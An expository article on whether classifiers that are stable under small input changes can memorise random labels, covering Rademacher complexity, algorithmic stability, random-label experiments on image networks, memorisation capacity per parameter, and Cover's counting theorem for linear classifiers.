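# Can stable classifiers memorise random labels? How the answer depends on the distribution of inputs

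## What it means for a stable classifier to memorise random labels

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for a message. In machine learning, a training procedure finds the rule by adjusting a model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until the rule gives the right category for most of the training examples. The categories of those examples are already known, so the rule is useful only if it also works on new inputs. A rule generalises when it does about as well on new inputs as on the training examples.

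Learning theorists try to prove in advance that a rule will generalise. One established way is to check whether any of the rules under consideration could match labels assigned by coin flips. If none can, a rule that matches the real labels has probably picked up a real pattern, but if the rules can match any labels, a perfect match is little evidence of one. Large neural networks have this problem. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained standard image networks on random labels, and the networks fitted them almost perfectly. Theorists have therefore looked for a smaller set of rules for which the argument still works. Stable classifiers, whose predictions survive small changes to the input, are a natural candidate. Whether they can memorise random labels depends on how the inputs are distributed and on how many parameters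 the model has.

### Training error and population error

Let an input x be a list of d numbers, that is, a point in d-dimensional space, and let its label y be −1 or +1. A binary classifier is a function f that takes each possible input to −1 or +1. The training set consists of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), which come independently from one probability distribution over inputs and labels. The 0-1 loss of f on a pair is 1 if f(x) differs from y and 0 if the two agree. Averaging that loss in two ways gives two error rates:

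R̂(f) = the fraction of the n training examples with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

R(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a new pair (x, y) from the same distribution

R̂(f) is the training error, or empirical risk, and R(f) is the population error, or population risk. If f is fixed before seeing the data, the two are close by the law of large numbers. In training, however, f is chosen using the data, so the two can be far apart. For example, a lookup table that stores the n training labels and outputs +1 everywhere else has zero training error, however badly it does on new inputs.

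Suppose we replace each label yᵢ with a fair coin flip σᵢ, equal to −1 or +1 and independent of the inputs. Every classifier then has a population error of exactly one half, because the inputs don't help to predict the labels. A classifier memorises the random labels if f(xᵢ) = σᵢ for all n examples. Its training error is then zero, so the gap between its training error and its population error is one half.

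### Rademacher complexity

To measure how well a whole class F of classifiers can do this, theorists use the Rademacher complexity:

Rad(F) = E [ sup over f in F of | (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ]

The sum runs over the n inputs, "sup" selects the best function in F, and E averages over the inputs and the coin flips. Each product σᵢ f(xᵢ) is +1 where f agrees with the coin flip and −1 otherwise, so the average inside the bars equals 1 minus twice f's error rate on the random labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes the definition as a search for the function whose outputs correlate best with random labels.

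At one extreme, suppose F contains only the two constant classifiers, "always +1" and "always −1". In 100 coin flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 8 on average, so Rad(F) is about 0.08, and the better constant classifier typically still gets 46% of the random labels wrong. At the other extreme, if F contains every possible classifier and the inputs are all distinct, some classifier in F matches every random label, so Rad(F) is 1.

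Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved the inequality that connects this quantity to generalisation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + Rad(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

(Their definition has a factor 2/n where the one above has 1/n, so their version of the bound contains half their complexity.) The last term is small for ordinary sample sizes (about 0.007 with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01), so the bound depends almost entirely on Rad(F).

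The coin flips come from the proof, and the real labels may still follow a pattern. The proof replaces the population error with the error on a second sample of n fresh examples. The two samples have the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other doesn't change the probabilities. If a coin flip determines whether each pair is swapped, the difference between the two errors becomes a sum of losses with random signs σᵢ. The 0-1 loss equals (1 − y f(x))/2, and a coin flip multiplied by a fixed label is still a coin flip, so the sum reduces to the correlation between f and random labels. The square-root term accounts for how far the largest gap between population and training error in the class can stray from its average. Replacing one training example changes that gap by at most 1/n, so it rarely strays far.

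The inequality only bounds the gap from above, but when a guarantee has to hold for every labelling, a class that fits coin flips well cannot have a small gap for every member. Suppose the true labels are themselves coin flips. The population error of f is then one half, and its training error is one half minus half its correlation with the coins, so the gap is exactly half the correlation. If F contains the negative of each of its members, the expected largest gap is therefore Rad(F)/2. The worst gap over all labellings lies between Rad(F)/2 and Rad(F), apart from the small square-root term.

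If F contains the negative of each of its classifiers, so does its subset of stable classifiers, because flipping every output of a classifier does not move its decision boundary. A proof that stable classifiers generalise uniformly, for any labels, is then equivalent, up to a factor of two, to a proof that they fit random labels badly. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) write that the task is to "control how well stable functions can fit random labels", and that this requires structural assumptions about the inputs.

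If some stable classifier in F can memorise random labels, then no guarantee that covers all of F and all labellings can be very useful. But the classifier that training finds on real labels may still generalise very well, so a failed bound is weaker evidence than a successful one.

Nobody can compute Rad(F) exactly for a large network, since that would mean finding the best-fitting function for each set of coin flips. Bartlett and Mendelson showed that one sample and one set of flips give a good estimate in principle, but this still requires a hard search over F. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls exact computation infeasible for modern models, and theorists work with upper bounds instead.

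### Counting functions and counting parameters

The simplest upper bound uses nothing about the functions except how many there are. If F is finite, with |F| members, then

Rad(F) ≤ √( 2 log(2|F|) / n )

where log is the natural logarithm. For a single function, the sum Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) adds up n independent coin flips, so it has typical size √n and a tail no heavier than that of a Gaussian variable with variance n. The absolute value doubles the number of sums to consider, from |F| to 2|F|. For any positive number λ, the average of exp(λ × the largest sum) is at most the total of the averages for the separate sums, which is at most 2|F| exp(λ²n/2). Taking logarithms, the expected largest sum is at most log(2|F|)/λ + λn/2. The best choice of λ makes this √(2n log(2|F|)), and dividing by n gives the bound.

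Because the bound depends on |F| only through a logarithm, it stays small even for very large classes. With 50,000 examples, it is at most 0.1 as long as log(2|F|) is at most 250, which allows more than 10¹⁰⁷ functions. But there are 2ⁿ ways to label n inputs, and at |F| = 2ⁿ the bound is about √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18 for large n, which is vacuous because Rad(F) can never exceed 1. A bound based only on |F| cannot rule out a perfect fit at this size, since 2ⁿ functions are enough to include one for every possible labelling. Yet if all 2ⁿ functions give nearly the same answers, the class fits random labels hardly better than a single function does. A tighter bound has to use some property of the functions other than their number, and the property considered here is stability.

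For a model with p parameters, log|F| serves as a proxy for p. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, the model can represent at most 2^(32p) functions, so log|F| is at most about 22p. More generally, von Berg and colleagues point out that if the parameters lie in a bounded region, the logarithm of the number of points in a uniform grid over that region grows in proportion to p. The finite-class bound is then of order √(p/n), which is useless for an overparameterised model, one with many more parameters than examples.

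For real-valued functions the grid does lose a little, and the theorems keep track of it. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, uses in place of log|F| the quantity

Q = p log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ)

Here W is the diameter of the region of allowed parameters, and J is the maximum rate at which the function's output changes with the parameters. The theorem fixes the accuracy ε, and δ is the probability of failure. As long as W and J are not astronomically large, Q is p times a logarithm.

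Replacing p with log|F| needs more care for yes-or-no classifiers. von Berg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that takes a single number x and outputs the sign of the score w·tanh(x), where the one parameter w lies between −1 and 1. The settings w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 are neighbours on any reasonable grid, yet their classifiers disagree at every input except x = 0. A grid over the parameters therefore need not come close to every classifier in the class. For this reason, their first theorem covers only finite classes, and for infinite classes they also require that the scores stay away from zero on average.

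### Fitting below the noise level

Memorising purely random labels is the extreme case. Real labels are usually part pattern and part noise, and the stability theorems apply to any model that fits some of the noise.

For real-valued functions with squared error, let g(x) be the true average label at input x. Peter defines the noise level σ² as the average variance of the label around g(x) (this σ is unrelated to the coin flips σᵢ). It is the error that remains when g(x) is predicted at every input. Suppose that a fixed rule determines the correct label, −1 or +1, and that each recorded label is wrong with probability 0.1. The average label at any input is then 0.8 or −0.8, and the noise level is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. A function fits ε below the noise level if its mean squared error on the training set is at most σ² − ε. With a large sample, a training error of 0.2 in this example means that the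 function has at least partly fitted some of the wrong labels. For pure coin flips, g is zero everywhere and the noise level is 1.

For classifiers, von Berg and colleagues use the 0-1 loss and replace σ² with R_min, the smallest population error that any member of F achieves. In the example, R_min is 0.1 if F contains the correct rule, and for coin-flip labels it is one half. If F contains no good rule, R_min is high even for clean labels, so unlike σ², it depends on how well F can fit the true rule as well as on label noise.

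A classifier with training error at most R_min − ε has a gap of at least ε, because its population error cannot be lower than R_min. So if a theorem guarantees that every stable classifier in F has a gap smaller than ε, no stable classifier in F can fit ε below the noise level. This turns a generalisation bound for stable functions into what the literature calls a law of robustness, under which a model that fits noisy labels with too few parameters must be unstable. When the labels contain no noise and F contains the correct rule, R_min is zero, so training error cannot fall below it and the law imposes no restriction.

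### Three meanings of "stable"

The word "stable" has at least three uses in this area, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

In the first use, a function is stable if changing the input a little does not change the prediction. The margin of f at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that f labels differently:

h(x) = inf { ‖x − z‖ : f(z) ≠ f(x) }

The class stability S(f) is the average of h(x) over the distribution of inputs. von Berg and colleagues take this definition, with small changes, from work by Liu and Hansen. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, a classifier that switches labels once, at ½, has class stability ¼, and one that alternates labels over 100 equal intervals has about 0.0025.

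The usual measure of stability for a real-valued function f is its Lipschitz constant L, the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. A small L means that f changes slowly. A classifier that jumps from −1 to +1 across a boundary has no finite Lipschitz constant, but most classifiers in practice take the sign of a real-valued score g, which may well have one. If g has Lipschitz constant L, its score must reach zero before the prediction at x flips, so the margin at x is at least |g(x)|/L. L alone does not measure the classifier's stability, because multiplying g by 10 multiplies L by 10 without changing any prediction.

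Class stability, S, is an average over the population, so it does not guarantee a minimum margin at any single input. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the n training points contribute nothing to this average. A classifier can therefore have a high S and still make abrupt exceptions at the training points to match their labels.

A training procedure is algorithmically stable if replacing one training example barely changes the performance of the classifier it produces. This property has little to do with margins. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same jagged function is algorithmically stable, although tiny changes to the input flip that function's predictions. A procedure that returns "always +1" or "always −1" according to the label of the first example depends entirely on that example, yet no change of input flips the predictions of the classifier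 it returns. Algorithmic stability also rules out memorising random labels. If a procedure memorises whatever labels it receives, reversing the label of one example reverses the prediction there, so the procedure is as unstable as possible. Zhang and colleagues raised a different objection, that uniform stability, the strictest version, takes no account of the labels and so cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

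The remaining sense of "stable" concerns gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves the parameters a short step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. At some settings of the parameters the training error is zero but rises so steeply nearby that, after the slightest displacement, the next steps overshoot and move away. A network is stable in this sense if gradient descent can stay near it after getting there. This kind of stability concerns displacements of the parameters, with the inputs held fixed.

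Stability under changes to the input is the main subject of what follows, and "stable" on its own has that meaning.

### A whole space and n points

Stability in this sense restricts a function over the entire input space, while memorising n random labels restricts it at only n points. The definitions alone don't determine whether a classifier can do both, because the answer depends on how far apart the training inputs are. If two training inputs lie 0.01 apart and receive opposite labels, any classifier that memorises both has a margin of at most 0.01 at each, and a sample full of such pairs would rule out smooth memorisers. If every pair of training inputs is at least a distance Δ apart, a smooth memoriser always exists. The labels differ by at most 2 over a distance of at least Δ, so on the sample they form a function with Lipschitz constant at most 2/Δ, and a classical theorem of McShane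 and Kirszbraun extends any such function to the whole space without increasing the constant. The sign of the extended function has a margin of at least Δ/2 at every training point. The theorem does not provide a model with few parameters that contains such a function for each of the 2ⁿ labellings.

Proofs that smooth functions fit random labels badly start by bounding how far a function's value at a random input is from its average. If this distance is usually small, the function is nearly constant on the inputs that occur and cannot match random labels. Von Berg and colleagues explain why this step needs an assumption about the inputs. Any function with values between −1 and 1, smooth or not, differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/2). If we know only that the inputs lie in a region of diameter D, the standard bound for a function with Lipschitz constant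 L is of order exp(−2t²/(D²L²)), which is an improvement only when L is below 2/D. The bound therefore helps only when memorising is already impossible, because such a function varies by less than 2 across the region and cannot equal +1 at one training point and −1 at another.

Isoperimetry, an assumption that Gaussian inputs satisfy, extends the useful range to Lipschitz constants of order √d. Peter notes that Wu, Huang and Zhang proved weaker laws without it, for arbitrary bounded inputs. The definition of stability and the random labels are the same in all these cases. Only the distribution of the n points differs, and it must turn a restriction on the function over the whole space into a restriction on its values at those points.

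## Image networks trained on random labels

A network with far more parameters than training examples can still fail to memorise arbitrary labels if gradient descent never finds parameters that fit them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens on two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million larger images in 1,000 classes.

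### The experiments

The CIFAR10 experiments used four networks with 24 to 35 parameters per training image. Two were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that scan an image with small filters. The other two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which connect every pixel to every unit in the first layer. The ImageNet experiments used the full-sized Inception V3.

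The experiments trained each network on the original data and on several altered copies. In one copy, a random class replaced each label. Three other copies kept the labels but changed the images. One rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, another rearranged each image differently, and the third replaced the images with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. All the copies used the same training settings as the original data.

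| Network on CIFAR10 | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels, no regularisation | Test accuracy, true labels, with regularisation | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 89.05% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 81.22% | 99.82% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 53.35% | 100% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 50.39% | 99.34% |

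After training on random labels, all four networks had a test accuracy of about 10%, which is chance level. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11%. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the network still fitted the whole training set, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The network had evidently learned the pattern that remained in the data and memorised the random labels.

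The networks fitted the scrambled images and the pure noise too. They started to fit random pixels sooner than random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images are easier to give arbitrary labels because they lie farther apart than photographs of the same category.

Regularisation is any addition to training meant to discourage fitting noise. The experiments used weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), dropout (switching off random units during training) and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or recoloured copies of the images). On the true ImageNet labels, test accuracy was 59.80% with none of these, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 77.84% with all three. Regularisation helped, but the unregularised network still scored far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation, since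 Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random labels even with dropout and weight decay. AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

Much simpler methods can also memorise random labels. Rong, Khant and colleagues, in *The Label Recorder Method*, shuffled the labels of 300 images of handwritten zeros and ones and measured training accuracy over 500 trials. A nearest-neighbour rule scored 100%, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour. Decision trees of depth 16 also scored 100%, while logistic regression scored only 66%. Accuracy also depended on the inputs. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which separates classes with a curved boundary, scored 63% on the digits and 100% on uniformly random inputs. Rong and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering, since the digits lie close together and shuffling puts opposite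 labels side by side.

### Which bounds fail

A class that fits random labels has a Rademacher complexity near 1, so the bound based on it allows a population error of up to 1. The small Inception network, trained on true labels, had a test error of only about 14%. Bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, fail for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues inferred, rather than computed, the Rademacher complexity from a few random labellings with 10 or 1,000 possible labels, and they expect the same result with two.

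*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiments count against the view that training explores only a small and simple part of what a network can represent. If that part were simple, training error and population error would be close for any labels. With random labels the population error is at chance level, so the training error would have to be high too, but in the experiments it was almost zero.

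The result applies to the set of all functions that training can reach, whatever the labels. A bound could still hold for a smaller set, such as the stable functions, if that set excludes functions that memorise random labels. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) say it is still unclear whether explanations of this type apply to practical networks, and they cite both negative and encouraging results.

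### Leaving one example out

Algorithmic stability offers another way to prove a generalisation bound, without limiting the set of functions. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2017) gives the standard worst-case definition. A procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for every possible training set, replacing one example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most ε. The expected gap between training error and population error is then at most ε.

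Suppose a procedure fits whatever labels it receives, and its training set S consists of n distinct inputs with coin-flip labels σᵢ. Let A(S) be the classifier it returns when trained on S, and A(S∖i) the one it returns when trained without example i.

1. A(S) is right at xᵢ, because the procedure fits every label.
2. A(S∖i) depends only on the other examples, and their labels are independent of σᵢ. Whatever it predicts at xᵢ is therefore right with probability one half.
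3. The expected 0-1 loss at xᵢ is 0 with the example and ½ without it, so leaving the example out changes the expected loss by ½.

A worst case is at least as large as an average, so the worst-case constant for leaving out one example is at least ½. For replacing an example, ε is 1, because reversing a label reverses the prediction there. The bound on the gap is then at most 1, which is true of any classifier.

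The constant ε is a maximum over all training sets, including those with coin-flip labels, so it is still 1 even when the procedure trains on correctly labelled photographs. A proof that relies on ε therefore cannot show that the resulting classifier generalises.

The averaging argument works with approximate fits, so it applies here even though the experiments don't show that these networks fit every labelling. Inception V3 fitted about 95% of the random ImageNet labels. If it were trained without a given example, it would guess that example's label correctly about once in a thousand times. Leaving out one example therefore changes the expected loss on that example by about 0.95 on average, and a better analysis of the training method could not prove a smaller change. *Stability of SGD* (2021) proved matching upper and lower worst-case bounds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which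 uses one or a few examples at each step.

### Stability on a particular distribution

The natural reply is to drop the worst case and measure stability on the distribution that the data come from. In the definition that Kuzborskij and Lampert use, the training set S and a new example z are random draws from that distribution. S⁽ⁱ⁾ is S with z in place of its i-th example, and the procedure is ε-on-average stable if, for every i,

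E [ loss of A(S) at z − loss of A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) at z ] ≤ ε

The expected population error then exceeds the expected training error by at most ε. Training sets with random labels now matter only if the distribution produces them.

Suppose again that the procedure fits all its training labels. A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) has trained on z, so its loss on z is zero. A(S) has not trained on z, so its expected loss on z is the expected population error, which is therefore the smallest valid ε. For the unregularised Inception network, this is about 0.14 on the true CIFAR10 labels and about 0.90 on random ones, so this version of stability does distinguish the two cases.

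But this ε is also the quantity that the bound was supposed to control. The bound is useful only if ε can be estimated without knowing the population error, which Zhang and colleagues remark has been difficult. Kuzborskij and Lampert obtain such an estimate for SGD. When the loss is convex, their bound shrinks with the error at the starting point, provided that the steps are not too noisy. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, it also depends on how sharply the loss curves at that point. The leave-one-out argument does not apply to on-average stability, but these theorems do not cover the networks that memorised random labels, because they require a smooth loss and at most one pass through the data, and those networks made many passes. *Stability of SGD* leaves open which properties of data distributions would give better estimates.

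### Real patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found evidence that networks able to memorise everything do not learn real data by memorising it. They trained 100 perceptrons from different starting points for one pass through a set of handwritten digits. With the real digits, many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run and others were misclassified in nearly every run, which suggests that some examples fit shared patterns better than others. When noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce.

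They also randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels and tracked accuracy on separate, correctly labelled images. Accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had learned the real patterns first. Decision boundaries also moved closer to the data as accuracy fell.

Arpit and colleagues found that regularising with dropout, especially combined with training on adversarially altered images, greatly slowed the memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. They concluded that a measure of capacity that ignores the dataset is unlikely to explain generalisation.

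Learning patterns first can also yield a guarantee. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, add m unlabelled inputs with random labels to n properly labelled examples and train on the mixture. For two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

population error ≤ clean error + 1 − 2 × random error + (√2 × random error + 2 + m/(2n)) √( ln(4/δ) / m )

Here "clean error" and "random error" are the classifier's error rates on the two parts of the training set. Suppose n is 40,000, m is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, and the classifier gets 2% of the clean labels and 48% of the random ones wrong. The bound is then about 12%. If the classifier memorises the random labels, the random error is zero and the bound exceeds 100%.

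Apart from a small sampling error, the main term in this bound is never larger than the Rademacher complexity, because it measures how well one trained classifier fitted the random labels rather than how well the best function in the class could fit them. Garg and colleagues proved the bound for classifiers that minimise the 0-1 loss exactly, and a corresponding result for linear models trained by gradient descent. For deep networks they need an extra assumption, though the bound tracked test error closely in their experiments.

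A network trained on random labels can still learn something about the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on CIFAR10 images with random labels and then on fresh images. The first round of training sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, and the harm came from later layers that had specialised too much.

### When memorising rare examples helps

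Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner may have to memorise some labels to be accurate. Feldman uses "memorise" in a narrower sense, for labels that the procedure could not have predicted from the other examples:

mem(i) = Pr[ A(S) predicts yᵢ at xᵢ ] − Pr[ A(S∖i) predicts yᵢ at xᵢ ]

This is the change in the leave-one-out argument, measured on actual data. Its average over examples and training sets equals the population error minus the training error, if we ignore the difference between n and n − 1 examples. For the unregularised Inception network trained on true labels, the average is about 0.14.

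Feldman's model divides the inputs into many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. Every member of a subpopulation has the same label, but the learner doesn't know how common each subpopulation is. In a sample of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Such a singleton may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which is likely to come up again, or from one so rare that its label will hardly ever matter. A single example doesn't reveal which, so the learner has to fit both kinds to benefit from the more common one. Feldman proved that

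expected error ≥ optimal error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons misclassified)

τ₁ = E[ α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ] / E[ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that do so. A wrong label for one of them costs that much accuracy on future inputs.

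In a numerical example, Feldman takes 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With two labels, a learner that guesses on the singletons gets half of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × ½ × 0.47, or about 4 percentage points, to its error. The optimal error is 8.5%.

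The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n must make up a substantial share of the data. If there are none, ignoring the singletons costs almost nothing.
- The other examples must not reveal a singleton's label, either because they contain too little information or because extracting it would take too much computation.
- The prediction at a training point must usually agree with the prediction on the rest of its subpopulation. Otherwise one could reverse a classifier's answers at exactly the n training points and, for continuous inputs, leave its population error unchanged.

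A classifier that makes isolated exceptions at its training points violates the last assumption, so memorising does not improve its accuracy on new inputs. Feldman shows that the assumption holds for nearest-neighbour rules on well-separated clusters, and for large-margin linear classifiers when the subpopulations are nearly orthogonal.

When labels are noisy, the benefit of fitting an example is proportional to how much more likely its observed label is to be correct than any other label. A mislabelled singleton can still be worth fitting, since the learner cannot tell that its label is wrong. If the labels are coin flips, the benefit is zero. The argument may explain why accurate networks fit odd examples in real data, but it gives no reason to memorise purely random labels.

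It also limits how useful generalisation bounds are for choosing a model. Feldman considers learners that memorise k labels and guess elsewhere. Bounds from Rademacher complexity or average stability get worse as k grows, so anyone who chose the model with the lowest bound would fit none of the singletons. But in one of Feldman's examples, a learner that fits only half the dataset has an error more than 13 percentage points above the optimum.

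Some experiments suggest that memorisation improves accuracy. Differential privacy, a guarantee that limits the influence of any single training example, also limits memorisation. Feldman cites models whose accuracy was lower when they were trained privately, falling from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. Private training also adds noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later removed memorised examples from image datasets, and accuracy dropped significantly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, describes it as unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

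Feldman argues that Arpit and colleagues' dropout results don't show that memorisation is unnecessary, because nearly all of their regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, with a test accuracy of at most 78%. By the formula above, these networks had memorised many of the real labels.

### Bits per parameter

None of these experiments measured how much more the networks could have stored. A random choice among 10 classes carries about 3.3 bits, so the random CIFAR10 labels contained about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter of the small Inception network.

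In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style language models on increasing amounts of random data until the models could memorise no more. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and the data were sequences of 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved when the training sequences are compressed using the probabilities that the trained model assigns to them.

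The models stored small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount stored levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the highest amount as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the parameter values that store the most. They are also far below the limit of 32 bits per parameter obtained by counting all representable functions.

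Other measurements agree that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but not on the constant:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' design in 96 training runs on random labels and found about 0.785 bits per parameter.
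- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters that are trained while the original model stays fixed. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an adapter stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. The largest dataset gave the highest reading, so the true capacity may be higher.

The adapter study also illustrates how much a reading can depend on training time. Several smaller models had a reading of zero on the largest dataset because no training sequence became compressible below 704 bits within 16,000 steps.

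Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual samples until the data exceeded their capacity, and then began to learn reusable patterns. Large language models are well past that point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters (about 32 gigabytes) and a training set of 15 trillion tokens (about 7 terabytes). Those parameters could not store 7 terabytes of random data. A bound based on random labels fails for the CIFAR10 networks because they have many more parameters than examples, but that reason does not apply to a model trained on so much data.

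## How many labels a model of a given size can fit

The capacities measured in training depend on which parameters gradient descent finds. Older mathematical results are only about whether, for every possible labelling of n points, some setting of the parameters of a model of a given size fits it. Most of these theorems don't require the model to be stable, so they give a baseline for judging how much larger a stable model must be.

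### Cover's count for linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each of the d input coordinates by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total, w·x. Its decision boundary is a flat surface through the origin, which is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3 and a hyperplane in general. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a forerunner of a better-known 1965 paper, counted how many of the 2ⁿ labellings of n points such a classifier can produce. The points must be in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. The number is then

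C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the theorem to Schläfli, who proved in the 19th century that n hyperplanes through the origin divide the space into C(n, d) regions.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short version of the proof, which adds one point at a time. The proof starts with a labelling of n points that some hyperplane produces, and adds a new point z.

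1. Suppose that one of the hyperplanes producing this labelling passes through z. Tilting it slightly puts z on either side without disturbing the other points, so the old labelling extends to two new ones.
2. Otherwise z lies on the same side of every hyperplane that produces the labelling, and the old labelling extends to only one.
3. A hyperplane that must contain z has one degree of freedom fewer. Projecting the other points along the line through z and the origin turns the problem into the same one in d−1 dimensions, so the first case covers C(n, d−1) labellings.

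This gives the recursion

C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

with C(1, d) = 2 for d ≥ 1, because a single point can take either label, and C(n, 0) = 0. The recursion has the form of Pascal's triangle, which is where the binomial coefficients come from.

For example, suppose four points in the plane lie at angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° from the horizontal axis. The recursion gives C(2, 2) = 4, C(3, 2) = 6 and C(4, 2) = 8, so lines through the origin can produce 8 of the 16 possible labellings. These are the ones in which the label changes at most once as the angle increases, which excludes the alternating labelling +, −, +, −.

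If the boundary need not pass through the origin, we can append a constant coordinate 1 to every input and use the formula with d+1 in place of d. For four points in the plane, no three on a line, a linear boundary can then produce C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

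### The threshold at n = 2d

Dividing C(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a linear classifier can fit random labels on the n points. This equals the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in n−1 fair coin flips. If n ≤ d, it is 1. At n = 2d, it is one half, because 2d−1 flips can't tie and are as likely to give fewer heads than tails as the reverse.

The change around 2d is abrupt in high dimensions. With d = 1,000, the chance that no linear classifier fits random labels on 1,800 points is about one in a million. With 2,200 points, the chance that some linear classifier fits them is about one in 100,000. Cover also considered adding randomly labelled points one by one until no linear classifier fits them all. The average number fitted is 2d, and Cover proposed two points per weight as the natural capacity of the model. The same figure holds for curved boundaries whose formula is linear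 in its parameters. For example, a general quadratic surface in 10 dimensions has 66 coefficients, so its capacity is 132 points.

These counts hardly depend on the distribution of inputs. Suppose the points are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every hyperplane through the origin probability zero. Then they are in general position with probability 1, so the count is the same for Gaussian, clustered or heavy-tailed inputs. The distribution matters only when we also require the classifier to be stable.

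Cover also used the recursion to study generalisation. Of the C(n, d) labellings that a linear classifier can produce, C(n, d−1) leave the label of a new point undetermined, because hyperplanes that produce the same labelling can pass on either side of it. For large d, these make up nearly all of the labellings at n = 2d, half at n = 3d and a tenth at n = 11d. A linear classifier that fits random labels on 2d points can therefore still give almost any new point either label.

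### VC dimension

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every labelling of the set, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Linear classifiers through the origin have V = d, because C(n, d) equals 2ⁿ only for n ≤ d. Allowing an offset raises V to d + 1.

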